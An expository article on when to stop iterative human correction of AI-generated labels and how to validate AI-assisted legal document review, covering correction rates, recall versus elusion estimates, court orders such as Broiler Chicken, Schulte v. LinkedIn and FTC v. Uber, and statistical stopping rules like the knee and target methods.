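# Stopping rules for iterative human correction of AI labels

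## What a correction rate measures

Data labelling means attaching to each item in a collection the answer a program should learn to give, such as the topic of a message, the animal in a photograph, or the grammatical role of a word. In many projects, an AI system now proposes these labels and people correct them. The corrections update the system, which then labels the next batch, and the cycle repeats until someone decides the work is finished. A stopping rule is a condition for that decision, ideally one the project fixed in advance.

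The correction rate is the share of reviewed labels that the reviewer changes. It is the easiest measure to use in a stopping rule because reviewing already produces the data. The rate can fall because the AI has learned the task or because reviewers have stopped finding its errors, so a fall alone does not show that the AI has learned.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a shop sorts its customer messages into four topics: billing, delivery, returns and other. An AI model proposes a topic, called the suggested label, for each of 1,000 messages. An employee sees every message beside its suggested label and either accepts the label or picks another. The shop then adds the reviewed messages to its training data and retrains the model, or, if the model is a general-purpose language model, rewrites its instructions. The updated model labels a new batch of 1,000 messages.

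*Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) describes nine rounds of such a loop on inventories of goods that notaries in Marseille wrote between 1258 and 1446. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, proposed which other word each word depends on and the relation between them. Pizzorno, the only annotator, corrected about 200 sentences a round, then trained a fresh model on everything corrected so far. The share of words that needed a change fell from 54% in the first round to 14–18% from the fifth round on. Pizzorno followed no formal rule and stopped on a subjective judgement that further corrections were improving the model little. Pizzorno afterwards recommended the correction rate as a stopping signal for projects that lack the resources for a separate test set.

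Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning*, built a tool for labelling flowcharts and phone screenshots. It uses the same cycle, with rounds of only five images, and they too offer its curves as a guide to early stopping. They track the accept rate, the share of the model's proposals that annotators leave unchanged. On flowcharts it rose to nearly 100%, yet annotators still had to add around a fifth of the items themselves because the model had missed them. Neither an accept rate nor a correction rate counts missed items, because there is no proposal to accept or correct.

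### Three meanings of "finished"

In a lawsuit, reviewers search a mass of documents for those relevant to the other side's request, and they are finished when they have found enough of them. The usual measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review has found. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, several of whom work for the software vendor Relativity, gives an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The review marks 100,000 as relevant and is right about 55,000 of those. The 900,000 it discards include the other 45,000 relevant documents. In total, 90,000 of the million labels are wrong, so the labels are 91% accurate, but recall is only 55%.

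When labels are only a means to a working model, correction is finished when the model stops improving, as shown by successive scores on a fixed test set. Those scores can level off for reasons that have little to do with label quality. Pizzorno, for example, judged that about a third of the final model's errors fell on points where a second annotator might plausibly decide differently, and that clearer guidelines would help there more than further rounds.

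Where the labels are the product, "finished" means that they are accurate enough. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) judge this by the error rate of each batch, the share of its items with a wrong label. Popular datasets can contain many errors. For CoNLL 2003, a dataset used to train programs that recognise names, they cite a count of 217 wrongly labelled sentences in 3,380, or 6.4%.

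### From corrections to errors

The correction rate counts what reviewers did. Getting from there to the errors that remain takes three more quantities. Let *e* be the error rate of the suggestions, *d* the detection rate (the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer changes) and *f* the overcorrection rate (the share of right suggestions that the reviewer changes). The correction rate *c* is then

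c = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The first term counts the wrong labels that reviewers changed, and the second counts the right labels they changed. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) presents the same quantities in a two-by-two table and calls 1 − *d* undercorrection.

Suppose a reviewer of the shop's 1,000 messages never changes a right label to a wrong one, so *f* is zero. If the model gets 50 messages wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of them, the reviewer makes 40 corrections and leaves 10 errors. If the model gets 160 wrong and the reviewer catches 25%, the reviewer still makes 40 corrections but leaves 120 errors. The correction rate is 4% in both cases, but the residual error, the share of labels still wrong when work stops, is 1% in the first and 12% in the second.

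Overcorrection inflates the correction rate. If the reviewer changes a fraction *f* = 1% of right labels, a batch of 1,000 suggestions that are all right will still produce about ten corrections, each of which replaces a right label with a wrong one. As the model improves, the correction rate falls towards *f* and stays there, so a rule to stop once corrections fall below 0.5% would never take effect.

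Changing a wrong label doesn't always fix it, either. The reviewer may move a message about a refund from "delivery" to "billing" when it belongs under "returns". If a quarter of the 40 corrections in the better batch replaced one wrong label with another, 20 labels would end up wrong instead of 10, at the same correction rate. *Where LLM Annotators Fail (2026)* studies a loop without human reviewers, in which a model revises a pool of AI-written labels until they stop changing. The first round accounts for 83–98% of all the changes. Because a change can also introduce an error, the study compares the results with the true labels as well. The changes brought a net gain in nine of ten settings, but in the tenth the labels stopped changing without one.

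Epidemiologists use the same equation, because medical tests also miss some cases and raise some false alarms. Solving it for the true rate gives e = (c − f) / (d − f), known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the false-alarm rate came from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people. When the condition being measured is rare, a small uncertainty about *f* outweighs all other sources of uncertainty. If *d* equals *f*, so that the reviewer changes right and wrong labels equally often, the formula divides by zero and *c* carries no information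 about *e*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same correction to error rates reported by AI judges, estimating *d* and *f* on items whose answers are known.

Pizzorno published enough figures to compare the two sides of the equation. The middle column below gives the share of words that each round's suggesting model got wrong on a fixed set of 200 test sentences, and the right-hand column gives the share of words the annotator changed in that round's batch.

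| Round | Wrong on the test sentences | Changed by the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| 2 | 36.2% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 38.3% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 35.3% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 29.6% | 14.1% |
| 6 | 28.1% | 17.8% |
| 7 | 18.7% | 15.6% |
| 8 | 18.3% | 17.8% |
| 9 | 7.6% | 18.0% |

The plateau in corrections was a poor guide to the model's accuracy here. Pizzorno describes the correction rate and the test scores as levelling off together, but between rounds five and nine the model's errors on the test sentences fell by about three quarters while the correction rate rose slightly. If the work had stopped when the rate first flattened, after round five, the final parser would have handled 72% of words correctly instead of 92%. If the test sentences are typical of the batches, the annotator caught at most half of the errors in round five, and in round nine changed many words that would be scored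 as correct on the test set. This inference is uncertain because the batches contained other, slightly longer sentences, and the test set is itself parser output that the same annotator corrected.

### Why the rate falls

The welcome explanation for a falling correction rate is that the model has seen more examples and its suggestions have improved, so *e* is lower. The residual error then falls too, provided that *d* stays constant.

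Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgement to be pulled towards a value they have already seen. An employee who sees "delivery" beside a message starts from that label and looks for reasons to change it, while someone with a blank field has to read the message and choose. This lowers *d*. A constant pull would make the correction rate low without making it fall, but the pull may well grow as reviewers come to trust the system or as its remaining mistakes become more plausible. A second reviewer who sees the same suggestion is not much of a safeguard because, as Beck and colleagues point out, agreement between the two may overstate the quality of the labels. Later experiments measure the strength of the pull by having some people label from scratch and others correct suggestions.

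Fatigue also lowers *d*, but over hours. A reviewer who has accepted 900 suggestions since the morning may read the next hundred less closely. The shop could check for this by shuffling each batch and comparing the correction rates for early and late items. If the model stays the same throughout a session, a drop in the rate cannot come from better suggestions. Speed alone does not show whether a reviewer is reading less closely. Pizzorno's time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50 over the nine rounds, but practice and better suggestions could explain that as well as less scrutiny could.

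Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors simply because errors are rarer, an effect best known from baggage screening. If so, *d* depends on *e*, and improving the model makes review less effective. Suppose that the shop's model improves from 16% errors to 5%, while the reviewer's detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. Corrections fall from 12.8% to 2%, which suggests a sixfold gain, but the residual error only falls from 3.2% to 3.0%.

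Finally, the correction rate depends on which items people review. In active learning, the model chooses the items a person labels next, often those it is least sure of. The correction rate then describes mostly hard items, and it can drop when those run out even if the model has learned nothing. A review queue selected by uncertainty also leaves out the model's confident errors, so the correction rate doesn't count them. *iSAGE (2026)*, a method for labelling aerial and satellite images, is based on the observation that a model's own scores don't distinguish these errors from its confident correct answers.

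### Random samples and the rule of three

All five explanations can produce the same curve, but checking the finished labels directly can distinguish between them. An audit sample is a set of items drawn at random, with known probability, to measure error rather than to train the model. Because the selection is random, the share of errors in the sample estimates the share in the whole collection, with calculable uncertainty. Software that flags suspicious labels is useful for repairs but gives no such estimate, and Klie and colleagues warn that samples chosen this way may give biased error rates.

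The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a batch of 1,000 items with 5% errors, Klie and colleagues put the interval at 5% plus or minus 4 points for a sample of 100, and plus or minus 2.75 points for a sample of 200. These intervals are too wide to certify a batch as 98% accurate, but samples of this size are more than enough for the shop's problem. A random sample of 100 from the batch with 12% residual error would contain about 12 wrong labels, and the chance that it would contain none is roughly three in a million.

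A project that only needs to accept or reject each batch can use acceptance sampling, which factories developed for inspecting goods. In one plan from Klie and colleagues for a batch of 1,000, a checker inspects 428 items and accepts the batch if no more than eight are wrong. The plan rejects a batch with 1% errors at most one time in a hundred and accepts a batch with 3% errors at most one time in ten.

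If a checker finds no errors in *n* random items, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If a share *p* of all labels is wrong, the chance that *n* random items are all correct is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. An error-free sample of 150 items therefore supports a claim of at most 2% errors, and one of 300 supports at most 1%.

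The derivation assumes that the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only a share *d* of errors, the bound grows to 3/(*n*·*d*), so 300 clean items mean an error rate of at most 1.25% when the detection rate is 80%, and 4% when it is 25%. If the detection rate is zero, there is no bound. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report a case close to this from their own company's food-ordering assistant. An automated gate passed all 100 test conversations in a batch, from which the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3%, but human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The gate reacted only to crashes and a few hard-coded checks, and nobody had connected it to the quality scores. The same arithmetic applies whether the checker is software or a person.

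Human checkers also make mistakes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever (2026)*, on the relabelling of the image collection ImageNet, describes a case study in which trained annotators re-examined difficult images where the AI model GPT-4o disagreed with them. About half the time, they admitted a mistake or adopted the model's answer. Because these were hard cases, the figure does not estimate the annotators' overall error rate, but it does show that a careful first answer can be wrong. Ahmadia and colleagues likewise do not treat human review as a gold standard. For the audit sample, they recommend blind review, in which the checker does not know how the item was classified before. The checker then reviews the disagreements with the earlier label visible and logs every answer that changes.

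## Court-supervised document review: the Broiler Chicken order and Schulte v. LinkedIn

In the discovery stage of a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other. The side that holds the documents searches its own files and hands over those that answer the request, which lawyers call responsive documents. Its opponent doesn't normally see the rest. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the producing side answerable for deciding that the search is complete. It requires a signature certifying that a reasonable inquiry supports the response, given the needs of the case and the amount at stake. The rule does not require anyone to read every document or find every responsive one.

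A lawyer's sense of having searched enough is unreliable. Ahmadia and colleagues recount a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which experienced legal practitioners searched a large collection by keyword. The practitioners believed they were finding at least 75% of the responsive documents, but they found about 20%.

Many large reviews now use technology-assisted review, in which a model ranks or classifies the documents and reviewers judge some of them. In its continuous form, reviewers read the documents the model ranks highest, and their decisions retrain the model. They usually stop when they find few responsive documents. Like a falling correction rate, this falling yield is ambiguous. The responsive documents may have run out, the model may be ranking a whole group of them too low, or the reviewers may be rejecting documents they should keep.

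### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A test that can separate these explanations comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case against American chicken producers. The magistrate judge, Gilbert (2018), required each producing party to run the test after it reasonably believed it had found substantially all of its responsive documents. The test therefore checks a stopping decision that the party has already made. The requirement covered reviews done entirely by hand as well as those that used software.

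The party begins by dividing its collection into three parts:

1. documents that the review identified as responsive;
2. documents that a human reviewer read and coded non-responsive;
3. documents that the software excluded, so that nobody read them.

The party then draws random samples of 500 documents from the first part, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third. If people read every document, the third part is empty, and the party draws 2,500 documents from the second part instead of 500.

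Next, the party mixes the 3,000 documents into one set and removes anything that shows where each came from or how it was coded. A subject-matter expert, who should be an attorney familiar with the requests and the issues, then codes them all again. The expert may have worked on the original review, as long as they can't see the earlier coding decisions.

The party sends the results to its opponent and to the special master, an expert whom the court appointed to supervise discovery. The results consist of a table of the 3,000 decisions, an estimate of recall, and a copy of each responsive document in the sample that the party had not already produced or marked for production, except those protected by legal privilege. The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If the second and third parts still hold a substantial number of responsive documents that are neither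 marginal nor duplicates, the review continues and the party repeats the test as warranted. The special master settles disagreements, and either side can take the matter to the judge.

Gilbert gave a recall of 70% to 80% as a guide to an adequate review, but a review can be adequate below that range or inadequate despite reaching it. The content of the missed documents also counts. At 72% recall, a review that missed thousands of copies of an industry newsletter is better than one that missed a short exchange between competitors about prices. The protocol is therefore less predictable than a fixed threshold, since a party cannot know beforehand that a given figure will settle whether its review is adequate. The protocol also does not specify how often a party may retest. Each extra test is another chance to pass by luck, a problem that sample-based rules with statistical guarantees have to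 solve.

The second sample is the protocol's most useful feature for judging reviewers. Many validation tests cover only the documents that the software set aside, on the assumption that people correctly classified the ones they read. Maura Grossman, the special master in the case, had good reason to doubt this. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study she wrote with Gordon Cormack, in which human assessors missed between 20% and 75% of all relevant documents. When reviewers' decisions also train the model, their mistakes can cause it to misclassify documents that nobody reads.

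### Working the recall formula

The formula scales each sample up to the size of the part it came from. Take a collection of a million documents, with these results:

| Part of the collection | Documents | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded responsive | 100,000 | 450 of 500 | 90,000 |
| Coded non-responsive by people | 200,000 | 10 of 500 | 4,000 |
| Never read | 700,000 | 60 of 2,000 | 21,000 |

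The recall estimate follows from the last column:

recall ≈ 90,000 / (90,000 + 4,000 + 21,000) ≈ 78%

The order's formula gives a single estimate, which has a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 82% because of sampling error. The estimate falls within Gilbert's range. It also shows that 21,000 of the 25,000 missed documents were among those nobody read.

If the reviewers had been careless and the expert had found 60 responsive documents instead of 10 in the second sample, the estimate of responsive documents missed by people would have risen from 4,000 to 24,000, and recall would have fallen to 67%. A test confined to the unread documents would have given the same result in both cases, because the number of documents the software missed would not have changed.

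Hiding the earlier decisions matters just as much. If the expert could see them and agreed with half of the wrong rejections, the estimated misses would drop from 25,000 to 12,500 and the recall estimate would rise to 88%, even though the review itself was no better.

### Why low elusion is not high recall

Lawyers often report a different figure, elusion, which is the share of discarded documents that are in fact responsive. It is cheaper to estimate because it needs only one sample, from the discard pile. It also tends to be a small number, which invites people to read an elusion of 3% as a recall of 97%. The two have different denominators. Elusion divides the missed documents by everything the review discarded, while recall depends on how they compare with all the responsive documents there are:

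recall = 1 − (elusion × documents discarded) / (all responsive documents)

When responsive documents are rare, the discarded documents far outnumber them, so even a very low elusion can mean that the review missed a large share of the responsive documents. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a collection of 500,000 documents. An initial random sample suggests that 2% of them, or 10,000, are responsive. The review classifies 8,500 documents as responsive and discards the other 491,500. A checker reads 1,500 of the discarded documents and finds ten responsive ones, so elusion is 0.67%. At that rate, the review missed about 3,290 of the estimated 10,000 responsive documents, which makes recall 67%.

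Although 1,500 documents is a substantial sample, the uncertainty is large because only ten of them were responsive. The 95% interval for elusion is about 0.35% to 1.2%. Because the discard pile is 49 times the size of the responsive total, the corresponding interval for recall is 41% to 83%. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the total of 10,000 as exact when that was also estimated from a sample. The Broiler Chicken formula does not need an earlier estimate of the total, because it uses samples of both the documents coded responsive and the discards.

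In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a 2024 case in the Northern District of California, the parties disagreed about whether to use recall or elusion to validate a search, according to the law firm Sidley. A producing party has a reason to prefer elusion, because in the example above it could truthfully report that more than 99% of the documents it discarded were irrelevant, even though it had missed a third of the responsive documents.

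### A blind pass, then an open one

All these estimates treat the expert's decisions as correct. If the expert overlooks the same share of responsive documents in every sample, estimated recall doesn't change, because the top and bottom of the recall fraction shrink by the same proportion. But wrongly marking irrelevant documents as responsive lowers estimated recall, because most of the irrelevant documents are in the discard pile, where such errors count as misses. In the million-document example, an expert who made this mistake on 1% of irrelevant documents would add about 8,750 documents to the estimated misses and only 100 to the estimated finds, lowering estimated recall from 78% to 73%.

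Ahmadia and colleagues recommend an open second pass, which the Broiler Chicken protocol lacks. In this pass, validators reconsider their disagreements with the original review and can catch such mistakes. The log of changed answers also gives a "self-overturn" rate, which measures how often validators reversed themselves.

With only two possible codes, any change in the second pass brings the validator into agreement with the original review, so the pass can only raise the measured recall. If the expert in the example withdrew 20 of the 60 responsive calls among the unread documents, estimated recall would rise from 78% to 83%. The expert may have corrected real mistakes, or may have deferred to the original decision now visible on the screen, an effect measured in experiments on anchoring. The second pass also doesn't correct documents that the validator and the original review both got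 wrong. The log makes the procedure defensible because it lets an outsider calculate recall before the changes as well as after them, when the figure is most favourable to the party reporting it.

Three of the five authors work for Relativity. Readers can check their sampling advice with arithmetic, without having to trust the company. Their comparison of people with machines warrants more caution, because both recall figures they cite, about 55% for human reviewers and 96% for a generative AI system, come from a Relativity publication.

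### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In Schulte v. LinkedIn, an antitrust class action in the Northern District of California, subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accuse it of monopolising its market. A 2026 discovery dispute in the case concerned aiR, Relativity's generative AI tool. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs in May that it would filter its files with 25 search strings and then use aiR, which uses a language model to compare each document with written instructions. The filtered set contained 204,444 documents. When the plaintiffs asked for details, LinkedIn added that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category of decision.

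The plaintiffs objected to the search strings, which they wanted the court to forbid, and to the lack of figures. They asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking aiR's decisions. They did not object to the AI making those decisions. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal court to accept generative AI in this role, but the court applied existing rules to a practice that nobody had challenged.

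Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests in an order she signed on 30 June. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) explain in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that she gave two reasons for withholding the figures. First, the parties had already agreed a protocol for electronic documents, which required a party only to disclose that it intended to use technology-assisted review to filter out non-responsive documents. Beeler treated aiR as a form of such review, so LinkedIn had done what the protocol required. Second, courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning inquiries into how an opponent ran its search, and a party seeking it must identify a specific deficiency in what it received. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the filtered set, which Beeler held was not enough.

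The samples LinkedIn described could in principle have produced an elusion estimate, since one would come from the documents that aiR marked non-responsive. But in describing them, LinkedIn did not state their size or whether the people checking them could see aiR's decisions. Whether they could see the decisions matters because aiR supplies a written rationale with each one, and Ahmadia and colleagues warn that such explanations may make reviewers rely on the tool too much.

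Tests of aiR's output also miss any responsive documents that the search strings removed beforehand. If the strings kept 80% of the responsive documents and the review then found 78% of those, LinkedIn would produce about 62% of all responsive documents. The Broiler Chicken protocol has the same gap because it measures recall only among the documents left after keyword filtering, though Gilbert let a requesting party propose a few people whose email should go to the software unfiltered.

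Beeler declined to forbid filtering because the plaintiffs had not shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow, and because the alternative was expensive. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) reports that two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and that the search covered 19 people's files. Beeler's order, which does not bind other courts, required the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to return with specific objections. ComplexDiscovery had seen no further ruling on the strings by early August.

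### FTC v. Uber

Two days after Beeler signed her order, Thomas Hixson, another magistrate judge in the same district, ordered Uber to let the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) check its reviewers' decisions. The FTC had sued Uber, whose reviewers were using their decisions to train a conventional model. They had coded about 10% of documents as responsive. Uber said the rate was low because its broad search terms brought in many irrelevant documents, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly.

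This is the same ambiguity that affects the correction rate, and Hixson recognised that the rate could not resolve it. He wrote that "[t]here is no real way to answer that question without data" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court*, 2026). He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had coded non-responsive in the first training set.

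A sample of that size is large enough to distinguish between the two explanations. At a 10% rate, reviewers reject nine documents for every one they accept. If the FTC found 15 responsive documents among the 300, or 5%, the reviewers would have missed nearly one document for every two they found. Their recall on the training set would then be about 69%, even if every document they accepted was responsive. If the FTC found none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on the share of wrong rejections, which implies recall above roughly 92%.

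Uber objected that documents used for training were work product, legally protected material that reveals a lawyer's thinking. Hixson answered that the same reasoning would also protect the responsive documents, so no review would ever lead to a production. He also relied on Winfield v. City of New York, a 2017 case in which the court ordered a similar sample of 300.

Under the Broiler Chicken protocol, the expert works for the producing party, and the opponent receives copies only of documents that the expert considers responsive, so it has to trust the expert's judgment about the rest. An expert who shares the reviewers' overly narrow reading of a request will confirm their rejections, even in a blind review. Hixson's sample in Uber's case lets the opponent read rejected documents itself, so it can challenge the reviewers' reading of the request as well as mistakes in applying it.

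However, the sample measures only early human decisions and does not estimate the final production's recall. Hixson accepted this partly because Uber could deliver the sample by 10 July, three days before its deadline for producing documents. He also reasoned that the reviewers had probably been consistent, because the 10% rate had stayed fairly constant. Consistency makes the early decisions a fair guide to the later ones, although reviewers can be consistently wrong. The FTC had also asked him to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%. He refused, because changing it 11 days before the deadline was not practical.

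### Who should see the results

In *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) compare the two California orders and note that courts have long been split on how much a party must reveal about technology-assisted review. They think LinkedIn's position rested heavily on the protocol the parties had agreed to, and that a court might decide differently without such an agreement. The requests also differed, since the FTC wanted documents and the Schulte plaintiffs wanted statistics about the process. Still, the reasoning in the two orders is hard to reconcile fully, because Beeler would not order a check on the basis of a suspicious number, while Hixson ordered one because the number was suspicious and could not be interpreted without it.

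Lawyers who favour Beeler's approach argue that a party knows its own files best and should be free to choose how to search them. Toal and colleagues would require evidence that responsive material is missing before a court allows an audit, whatever the technology. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) adds that generative AI is only a new tool in an established process and requires no extra disclosure. Confidentiality is another concern, because the instructions that lawyers write for a language model can reveal how they see the case. Ahmadia and colleagues fear that lawyers will avoid useful tools if they might have to disclose those instructions.

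Requiring a specific deficiency first is a problem because the requesting party has to find it in documents it has not received. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the producing party holds the data needed to measure elusion. The requesting party can sometimes notice a missing email thread or compare the production with documents from another source, but a review can miss many relevant documents that neither check would reveal.

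Confidentiality is a strong reason to protect instructions, but it is a weak reason to withhold totals because a recall estimate with its interval shows how well the review worked and reveals almost nothing about legal strategy. Ahmadia and colleagues, despite their ties to the vendor, make a similar distinction. They say a party may want to protect instructions, training decisions and detailed error analysis, but that validation methods and results are typically open to disclosure if an opponent challenges the review. Disclosure also needs to include the counts behind the percentages, because converting elusion to recall requires the size of the discard pile and the number of responsive documents. In an earlier case over sexual assaults on passengers, Uber had agreed to disclose its recall, but the parties still fought over whether it must disclose the quantities used to calculate it.

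ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) draws the lesson from Schulte that parties can avoid disputes over disclosure by agreeing on it before the review starts. An example came from the same district a week after Beeler's order, in James v. Cerebras Systems. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the agreed protocol provides for logs of the instructions given to the AI, sampling of the discarded documents at a 95% confidence level, and a maximum elusion of 3%.

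That maximum is a stopping condition fixed in advance, but it does not by itself ensure high recall. The million-document review above would pass with an elusion of 2.8% and a recall of 78%, and the review with 67% recall would pass with an elusion of 0.67%. If only 2% of documents were responsive, a party that discarded the whole collection would also pass, with an elusion of 2% and a recall of zero.

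## Stopping a document search with a recall guarantee

The Broiler Chicken protocol tests a search after the party running it has decided to stop, so the party still needs a way to make that decision. In a continuous review, the decision comes up after every batch of a few hundred documents. Most stopping rules are based on how quickly relevant documents turn up. A few use a hidden random sample instead, which makes it possible to guarantee a level of recall.

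### Rules that watch the rate of finds

The simplest rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant documents. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) mentions a version that stops after 50 in a row. If those 50 were a random sample of the unread documents, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of the unread documents are relevant. With 100,000 unread, up to 6,000 could still be relevant. The 50 actually come from the top of the model's ranking, so the rest should be less likely to be relevant, but only if the model ranks well.

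Other rules set a budget. A team can fix the number of rounds in advance, which makes the cost predictable but ignores how many relevant documents there are. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes a rule that stops a review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant document found. The figure 2,399 comes from a sample size that became popular among lawyers. A random sample of that size estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, but the documents counted under this rule are not a random sample.

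A more careful rule uses the curve of relevant documents found against documents read, which climbs steeply and then flattens. *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2016) proposed the knee method, which locates the bend in this curve and divides the slope before it by the slope after it. The review stops when this ratio reaches 6, as long as reviewers have read at least 1,000 documents. If they have found fewer than 150 relevant ones, the ratio has to be higher. Suppose the first 2,000 documents contain 1,000 relevant ones and the next 1,000 contain only 40. The slopes are 0.5 and 0.04, the ratio is about 12, and the review stops. A variant, the budget method, also requires a minimum amount of reading, which is larger when relevant documents are rare.

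Yang and colleagues compared such rules in 450 simulated reviews of Reuters news articles, covering 45 topics with ten different starting articles each. The simulation used the articles' existing topic labels in place of reviewers' judgments, with 200 articles reviewed per round. The table gives results for a recall target of 70%. The middle column is the root mean squared error, which treats overshooting and undershooting the target alike. The cost includes the extra reading needed to reach the target when a rule stopped too soon.

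| Rule | Typical distance from 70% recall | Cost, as a multiple of the cheapest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first batch with 20 or fewer relevant articles | 50 points | 13.7 |
| The same, but wait three more rounds | 35 points | 5.2 |
| 2,399 plus 1.2 per find | 26 points | 3.8 |
| Budget method | 18 points | 4.0 |
| Knee method | 18 points | 2.4 |
| Sum of the model's probabilities, with a safety margin | 21 points | 2.4 |

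The rule in the first row is the most similar to stopping when the correction rate falls below a threshold, and it performed worst. It often stopped very early, when the model was still too poorly trained to find the remaining relevant articles.

The paper's own proposal, in the last row, estimates recall by dividing the sum of the model's predicted probabilities of relevance for the articles already read by the sum for the whole collection. Without the safety margin, this estimate was too low on easy topics, where the model rated many unread articles as likely to be relevant, and too high on hard topics, where it rated few that way. Because the estimate relies on the same model to predict how many relevant articles it has missed, it tends to be wrong where accuracy matters most.

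In Cormack and Grossman's own tests, the knee method reached 70% recall on at least 93% of the topics in each of eight test collections. But a bend in the curve shows only that the model has run out of relevant documents it can identify. Relevant documents that use different vocabulary may be much further down the ranking, and good results on past collections don't rule this out for a new one.

### Ten hidden documents

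Cormack and Grossman also proposed a rule with a proof, called the target method. Reviewers first draw documents at random until they have found ten relevant ones. They then run the search without using the labels of these ten, and stop when it has retrieved all ten.

This works because the ten hidden documents are a random sample of the relevant ones. The search stops short of 70% recall only if all ten are among the first 70% of relevant documents it would find. The chance of that is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, so recall is at least 70% with 97% confidence. The 2016 paper gives only 95% because its proof uses a rougher approximation, which amounts to the rule of three. By that rule, a search that finds all ten hidden documents misses at most about three tenths of all relevant documents.

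The guarantee holds however the search is done, so lawyers can mix the model's suggestions with keyword searches and their own knowledge of the case, as long as nobody uses the hidden documents. The method also guards against the model ranking a whole group of relevant documents too low. If the group makes up 30% of all relevant documents, there is a 2.8% chance that none of the ten hidden documents belongs to it. Otherwise, the search cannot stop until it has reached at least one document in the group.

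The target method's main drawback is that reviewers may have to read many randomly chosen documents to find ten relevant ones. If 1% of the collection is relevant, they must read about 1,000 documents, and if 0.01% is relevant, about 100,000. One of the test collections had 50 topics, each with at most 610 relevant documents among 804,414 news articles. On that collection, the target method required reviewers to read 133,788 articles on average, compared with 3,857 for the knee method, and both methods reached 70% recall on at least 98% of topics.

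### The quantile rule

The target method is limited to one recall level and one sample size. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) extends it to any recall target, confidence level and sample size. The extended rule fixes in advance how many of the hidden documents the search must find before it stops.

A team that stops as soon as its estimated recall reaches the target will often fall short of it. For example, a team that wants 80% recall and has hidden ten relevant documents might stop when the search has found eight of them. The estimated recall is then exactly 80%, but the true recall will be lower in about two reviews out of three, and will average 8/11, or 73%. Because the team keeps checking the estimate and stops the first time it reaches 80%, it is likely to stop when the estimate is too high.

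The correct number follows from the same picture of a line of documents. Let *r* be the number of hidden documents, *t* the recall target and *j* the number that the search must find before it stops. When the search has reached recall *t*, each hidden document has a probability *t* of being among those found, so the number found follows a binomial distribution. The rule stops too early only if the search has already found *j* or more by then. For 95% confidence, *j* must be the smallest number for which

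P(at least *j* found) = Σₖ₌ⱼʳ C(r, k) · tᵏ · (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≤ 5%

Here C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents out of *r*. For a recall target of 80%, 13 hidden documents are too few, because the search could find all 13 before reaching the target with a probability of 0.8¹³, or 5.5%. With 14, the probability is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, so the smallest usable sample is 14 relevant documents, and the search must find them all before stopping. With 22, it can stop while one is still missing, since 0.8²² + 22 × 0.2 × 0.8²¹ is 4.8%.

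| Hidden relevant documents | Number the search must find | Number that may be missing | Average recall at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 0 | 93% |
| 22 | 21 | 1 | 91% |
| 30 | 28 | 2 | 90% |
| 63 | 56 | 7 | 88% |
| 158 | 135 | 23 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 77 | 83% |

Every row guarantees at least 80% recall with 95% confidence. The average recall in the last column is *j*/(*r* + 1). It falls as the sample grows because a smaller sample requires a higher average recall to meet the same guarantee.

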